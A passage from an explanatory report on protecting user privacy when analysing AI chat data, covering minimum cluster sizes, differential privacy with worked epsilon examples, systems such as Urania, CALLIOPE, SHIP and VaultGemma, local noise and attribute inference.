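| CanaryBench | 25 | Conversations in a cluster |
| OpenAI's study of ChatGPT | 100 | Users behind a published result |
| Microsoft's study of Copilot | More than 200 | Users behind a published figure |
| Google searches, wording | More than 50 | Signed-in users who searched for the same name or thing within 13 months |
| Google searches, details such as location | 1,000 | Signed-in users per day with the same language, location and type of device |

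These numbers are not directly comparable. Google has to share individual searches, so its minimums control which details can appear in a record, while the others control which totals or descriptions a reader can see.

A larger minimum cluster size makes it less likely that one person's details will shape a description, and it forces an attacker to add more chats. It also hides unusual uses, which may be the ones researchers most want to find. Mehta's minimum of 25 reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

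Readers can also use subtraction to work out the size of a small group that a report withholds. In Anthropic's example, a report on 100 conversations gives 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, and omits the third category because it is too small. A reader can still work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person.

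Anthropic sets no fixed minimum size for a cluster. It points out that narrowing a cluster to twenty real people matters much less if they like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship. This is reasonable, but someone then has to judge how sensitive each topic is, which a fixed minimum was supposed to avoid.

### What the provider still knows

All these protections guard against people who read the results. Anthropic says its list of threats does not cover its own handling of user data or its internal use of the tool. The company still has the conversations and knows whose accounts they came from.

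The provider's model also has to judge each conversation before anyone can count the results, so aggregation cannot prevent those judgments. In the Oxford group's study of how people feel while they use Claude, Claude had to judge the feelings expressed in each of about 250,000 conversations. Aggregation kept the individual judgments from the researchers.

Some of these judgments have little basis. Anthropic warns that if a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one even without evidence. In its example, a study of attitudes to running might record that a user dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. A total based on such guesses would be wrong, but nobody could trace it to that user. If the provider attached the same guess to the user's account, it could affect what they see.

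Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* promises users that Clio's insights concern only broad patterns and never any specific individual. But Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety investigations skip the minimum cluster sizes and the final check, and that a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. Anthropic has used these investigations to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam. That is a reasonable use, but the same system can study groups or find individuals, depending on which protections the provider switches on.

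An aggregate figure that identifies no one can still be used to infer something about a particular person. Suppose a study of a million conversations finds that 70% of people who ask for help with a rent increase are short of money. Readers couldn't identify Sam, a user who asked for such help, from that figure. But the provider knows what Sam asked, so it can infer a 70% chance that Sam is short of money, whether or not Sam's chat was in the study.

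Anthropic does not treat such patterns as a privacy harm, because finding them is the purpose of the research. Dwork takes the same view of the smoking study. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a total can expose something sensitive about a community without revealing anything specific to one member. Raising the minimum group size would not protect Sam from the provider's guess, because figures based on more people are usually more reliable.

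## What can differential privacy protect in chat data?

A minimum cluster size doesn't protect a user if an attacker can supply the rest of the cluster. Differential privacy still works against an attacker who knows every other chat in the data. The data holder adds random noise to a result before publishing it, which limits how much the result can reveal about whether a particular chat was included.

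### One chat about epilepsy

Suppose a provider publishes how many of last month's chats were about epilepsy. The true number is 412, and one of those chats is Sam's. An observer who knows about the other 411 learns from the exact figure that Sam asked about epilepsy. If the provider adds noise and publishes 411 or 414 instead, the observer can't be sure.

The standard definition, given by Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record, such as Sam's chat. M is the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, and S is any set of possible results. M is differentially private if this holds for every such pair of datasets and every S:

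Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing Sam's chat can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε (epsilon), apart from a small extra probability δ (delta). A smaller ε means stronger protection. δ allows for rare failures and has to be tiny. For example, a provider that published each chat in full with a probability of one in a million would satisfy the rule with δ = 0.000001, but would still expose about one chat in every million.

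The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the result. For a count of chats, the sensitivity is 1. The provider can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The average size of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε. At ε = 1, the noise averages one chat and stays within three chats 95% of the time, so the count is still useful. At ε = 10, it averages a tenth of a chat, and anyone who rounds the published figure to the nearest whole number gets the exact count 99% of the time.

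The definition also limits how much the count can change the observer's belief. When δ is zero, seeing the count can multiply the observer's odds, whatever they were before, by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

| Belief beforehand that Sam asked | Highest belief afterwards, ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23% | 99.96% |
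| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 99.995% |

An ε of 10 therefore guarantees very little, although a particular attacker may learn much less than the limit allows.

Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes how Google studies its Recorder app. A language model sorts recordings into types such as reminders or business meetings, and the developers see a noisy total for each type.

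### The 2020 census

The largest test of differential privacy on quasi-identifiers was the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau added noise to its counts of people by age, sex, race and place, but left the state populations exact. It added the noise because of the attack on the 2010 tables that John Abowd described in court.

Alabama sued unsuccessfully to stop the bureau from using the method. Demographers complained that the noise would distort figures for small towns and minority groups, which governments use to draw voting districts and distribute money. Some also doubted that the risk justified the damage, and Francis's finding that a simple guess beat the bureau's attack supports them. The bureau responded to complaints about accuracy by raising ε, which reached about 19.6 for the tables used in redistricting. At that level, an observer's odds could, in the worst case, grow by a factor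 of more than 300 million. The bureau divided this ε among many tables, so any single figure reveals far less, but the formal guarantee for all of them together is weak.

### Finding topics without showing the chats

A noisy count requires someone to choose the category in advance. Google researchers built Urania to discover categories, as Clio does, but with a formal privacy guarantee.

Like Clio, Urania first turns summaries of the chats into embeddings. A clustering program with added noise picks the centres of the groups, and each chat joins the group with the nearest centre. Urania then adds noise to the size of each group and drops the small groups. It takes a sample of chats from each remaining group, and a model picks up to five keywords per chat from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword totals, and another model describes each group using only the top keywords.

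The model that writes the description in Urania never receives a chat or a summary, so it can't reveal more than the noisy totals do. A tenant's remark that his landlord is a bishop could appear in Clio's description, but it could appear in Urania's only if "bishop" was on the keyword list and scored highly after the noise was added.

The list could leak information if it came from the chats, so Urania can also add noise when building it. Suppose each chat contributes one keyword, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001. By the formula in *Urania*, a keyword gets onto the list only if its count plus noise exceeds 14. A word from a single chat passes less than one time in a million, while a word from 20 chats nearly always passes. If an attacker plants 14 chats containing a word, it passes 27% of the time without the victim's chat and 73% of the time with it. Seeing the word on the list would raise the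 attacker's belief that the victim's chat was included from 50% to 73%, the limit in the table. With a fixed minimum of 15 and no noise, the attacker would be certain.

Each noisy step weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. The researchers ran Urania on a public collection of real chats and compared its topics with those found by a simplified copy of Clio. With a total ε of 17, Urania covered 72% of those topics. Coverage fell to 46% at an ε of 14, 27% at 8 and 8% at 5, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to about 300. At an ε of 17, the observer's odds could grow by a factor of 24 million, so in this test the useful results came with almost no formal protection.

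A language model compared descriptions from Urania and a Clio-like system, and preferred Urania's 62 to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems scored below 1.4 out of 5 when the model rated them separately. One user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The Clio-like system put the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

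The researchers also tested privacy in 200 runs on 100 invented chats. In half the runs, one of the chats was about health. A simple detector tried to tell from the descriptions which runs included the health chat. Given one run of each kind, it would pick the right one 53% of the time for Urania and 58% for the Clio-like system, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few runs, a gap that small could easily be chance. The attack was also weak, since Annamalai and colleagues extracted far more from their own copy of Clio. The main reason to trust Urania is its proof, which covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet, though the strength of that guarantee depends on the chosen ε.

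### Newer systems

Urania loses so many topics partly because noise disrupts its clustering. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces the clustering with noisy keyword counts. A language model proposes topics from these counts, then sorts the chats into them. If the noise hides every keyword, the model uses its general knowledge to propose topics that people are likely to discuss. The topics become vaguer as ε shrinks, but they still make sense. On a dataset of about a million short requests, CALLIOPE cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

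*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) chooses the columns of a table to suit the questions analysts want to answer, sorts each chat into categories, and releases a synthetic table with roughly the same statistics as the real one. With ε = 1 on the WildChat collection, a language model answered 63% of factual questions correctly from this table and 6% from Urania's descriptions. The comparison favours SHIP because, unlike Urania, it was set up for the kinds of questions asked. SHIP's accuracy was no better at ε = 10 (59%), so noise probably wasn't the limiting factor.

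Google has since used Urania on a much larger scale. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used the Gemini assistant to make or edit images, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*. They found about 800 groups, including one of people who wanted pictures of themselves crying with celebrities in convenience stores. The total ε was at most 0.04, so the results could raise a belief of 50% to at most 51%.

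A large dataset makes such a small ε practical, because the same amount of noise matters less when counts are in the thousands. Random sampling also helps, as it did for Clio. If a provider runs an analysis with ε = 1 on a random one in every hundred chats, the effective ε for each chat in the full collection is about 0.017.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues still had to give up some accuracy. They write that the noise made it impossible to compare the wording of prompts precisely. They also couldn't check the model's classifications by reading the conversations, so classification errors may have made some of their figures wrong too.

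### Per chat or per person?

The ε of 0.04 protects one conversation, but a person may have hundreds. If Sam asked about epilepsy in 40 chats last month, removing them all would lower the count by 40, and noise that averages one chat would not hide that drop. Protecting each record is enough to protect each person in the census because each person has only one record.

If a guarantee of ε covers one chat, the guarantee for a person with k chats can be as weak as k × ε:

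| Guarantee for one chat | Person with 10 chats | With 100 chats | With 1,000 chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.04 | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |
| ε = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

At an ε of 4, a belief of 1% could rise to 36%. At an ε of 40, there is practically no limit on how far it could rise. A guarantee per message is weaker still, because one person can write many messages. The volunteers in Zaman and Garimella's study had written about a thousand each. These are worst cases, since most people's chats cover many subjects and only a few affect any one count. But someone with a long illness is more likely than most to ask about it repeatedly, and has more reason to want it kept private.

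For a simple count, the provider can fix this by counting people instead of chats. Sam then adds one to the total, however many times Sam asks. The provider could also use at most five chats from each person and add five times as much noise. Protecting all of a person's chats together is harder in systems that discover topics. *Urania* describes this as an open problem. Cohen and colleagues say it would be a more robust standard, but that they need more experiments to see how useful the results would be.

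Publishing repeatedly weakens the guarantee in a similar way. Suppose that the provider publishes a daily count of people who asked about epilepsy, with ε = 0.1 each day. Someone who asks every day is in all 365 counts, and simple addition gives a yearly ε of 36.5. Jayaraman and Evans give a tighter formula for k releases, which allows a small probability of failure δ:

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

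With δ = 0.000001, this comes to 10.0 + 3.8, or about 13.9, which is much lower than 36.5 but still far too high to give meaningful protection. Under simple addition, a yearly limit of 1 would allow an ε of only 0.0027 per day, and the noise would throw each daily count off by an average of 365 people. That error would hardly matter in a count of 50,000 people, but it would make a count of 40 people with a rare disease useless.

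### Training with noise

A provider that trains a model on users' chats has another reason to add noise, because the model might later repeat what somebody wrote. In ordinary training, each piece of text shifts the model's internal numbers slightly. Private training caps the size of each shift, adds up the shifts from many texts, and adds noise to the total before changing the model.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, using web pages, code and scientific articles rather than chats. The guarantee was an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. To test for memorisation, the researchers gave the model the beginnings of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it continued them word for word or nearly so. They found no memorised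 passages, while all the Gemma models they compared it with, trained without noise, had memorised some.

The noise made the model much less capable than a similar model without it, and closer to GPT-2, which is from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, without noise | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions | 11% | 40% | 6% |
| Easy science questions | 52% | 71% | 51% |
| Choosing a sensible ending to a passage | 39% | 61% | 48% |

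A provider could instead train on public text as usual and add noise only when fine-tuning the model on chats. This leaves the public text unprotected and still reduces accuracy. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model sorted news stories correctly 90% of the time without noise and 77% with ε = 8. On a harder test, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 80% to 48%. Tightening ε from 8 to 3 lowered accuracy by only about two more points on each test, so most of the loss came from adding noise at all.

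Private training can also leave gaps in a model's knowledge, which it fills with false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI systems and related topics, most of them too recent for the model to know about. They then asked it to write about those topics and checked its claims against the articles. When the model was trained without noise, 38% of its claims were correct, compared with 34% at ε = 16 and 32% at ε = 8. It had scored 33% before any fine-tuning, so it seems to have learned nothing useful about these topics at ε = 8, though it still wrote about them.

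In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. At an ε of 13 or less, it failed to learn even the facts it had seen 900 times. The training set was very small, which makes noise more damaging, so a provider with millions of chats should do better. Missing rare facts is good for privacy, because a diagnosis that appears only in Sam's chats should not end up in the model. But the same noise can also keep the model from learning rare facts that everyone would want it to know.

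VaultGemma's guarantee would also be weak for heavy users if a provider applied it to chats. Under the standard rule for groups of records, the guarantee becomes meaningless once one person contributes 12 sequences, or about 9,000 words, because the permitted probability of failure then exceeds 100%. A tighter analysis would raise this limit somewhat, but a long chat history can run to hundreds of sequences.

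### Noise in the message itself

In the methods described so far, the provider has the original chats and adds the noise itself. In local differential privacy, the user's device adds noise before sending anything, so the user doesn't have to trust the provider.

The simplest method for text keeps each word with some probability and otherwise replaces it with a random word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the probability of keeping a word is e^ε / (e^ε + 49,999). The table applies this method to a 50-word message in which three words, such as "ward", "loan" and "mum", are clues to the writer's age.

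| ε for each word | Words that survive | Chance that at least one clue survives | Worst-case ε for the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.02% | 50 |
| 10 | 31% | 67% | 500 |
| 12 | 76% | 99% | 600 |

At ε = 1, the assistant receives nonsense. At ε = 12, about one word in four is random. That may already be too many for a careful letter to a landlord, yet a reader would almost certainly see at least one clue to the writer's age. Clues to a trait are often redundant, so one can be enough for a guess, but the assistant usually needs most of the words in a request to understand it.

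More refined methods choose replacements with similar meanings, so "loan" might become "grant". The message then makes more sense, but "grant", like "loan", suggests that the writer is a student. The privacy guarantee is also weaker, because these methods hide the difference between "loan" and "grant" much better than the difference between "loan" and "yacht".

A device could also paraphrase the whole message with a language model that picks each word partly at random. The model gives every possible next word a score, and a setting called temperature controls how much the scores matter, with higher temperatures making the choice more random. If the scores span a range of 10, the ε for each word is at most 20 divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the total ε for a 50-word paraphrase is therefore at most 1,000. Reducing that limit to 10 would require a temperature of 100, at which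 the best word is only 1.1 times as likely as the worst, so the paraphrase would be gibberish.

A paraphrase generated at a normal temperature may still hide the writer's style or drop some clues, but almost none of that protection comes from the formal guarantee. Removing particular clues probably protects the writer more than adding noise to every word, for the same loss of meaning. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's local rewriter, which has no formal guarantee, more than halved the correct guesses and kept most of the meaning.

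### Why a private model can still guess

An assistant can't treat the message it is answering as one record among many, because its answer has to depend on that message. If its answers satisfied differential privacy with ε = 0.1 for whole messages, any given answer would be at most about 1.1 times as likely after a question about rent as after a question about cancer. The provider would learn almost nothing about the question from the answer, but the answer would also be almost useless to the user.

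Private training doesn't prevent the guess either. Suppose a provider trains a model on chats from a million people, not including Sam, with a strong privacy guarantee for each of them. Thousands mention waiting for a student loan, and most of those who do are young. Removing any one person would hardly change this pattern, so the model can learn it despite the noise added in training. When Sam later mentions a student loan, the model can infer Sam's age from what other people wrote. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result and so still allows general findings, such as an insurer learning that smoking causes cancer.

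The attacks in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* likewise still worked on people outside the training data when the networks had differential privacy.

Noise may make some guesses less accurate, particularly about small groups, because it can hide a pattern found in a few dozen chats but not one found in a million. A model trained with differential privacy might therefore still link student loans with youth but miss the clues that a particular borrower is 50, and wrongly guess that she is young.
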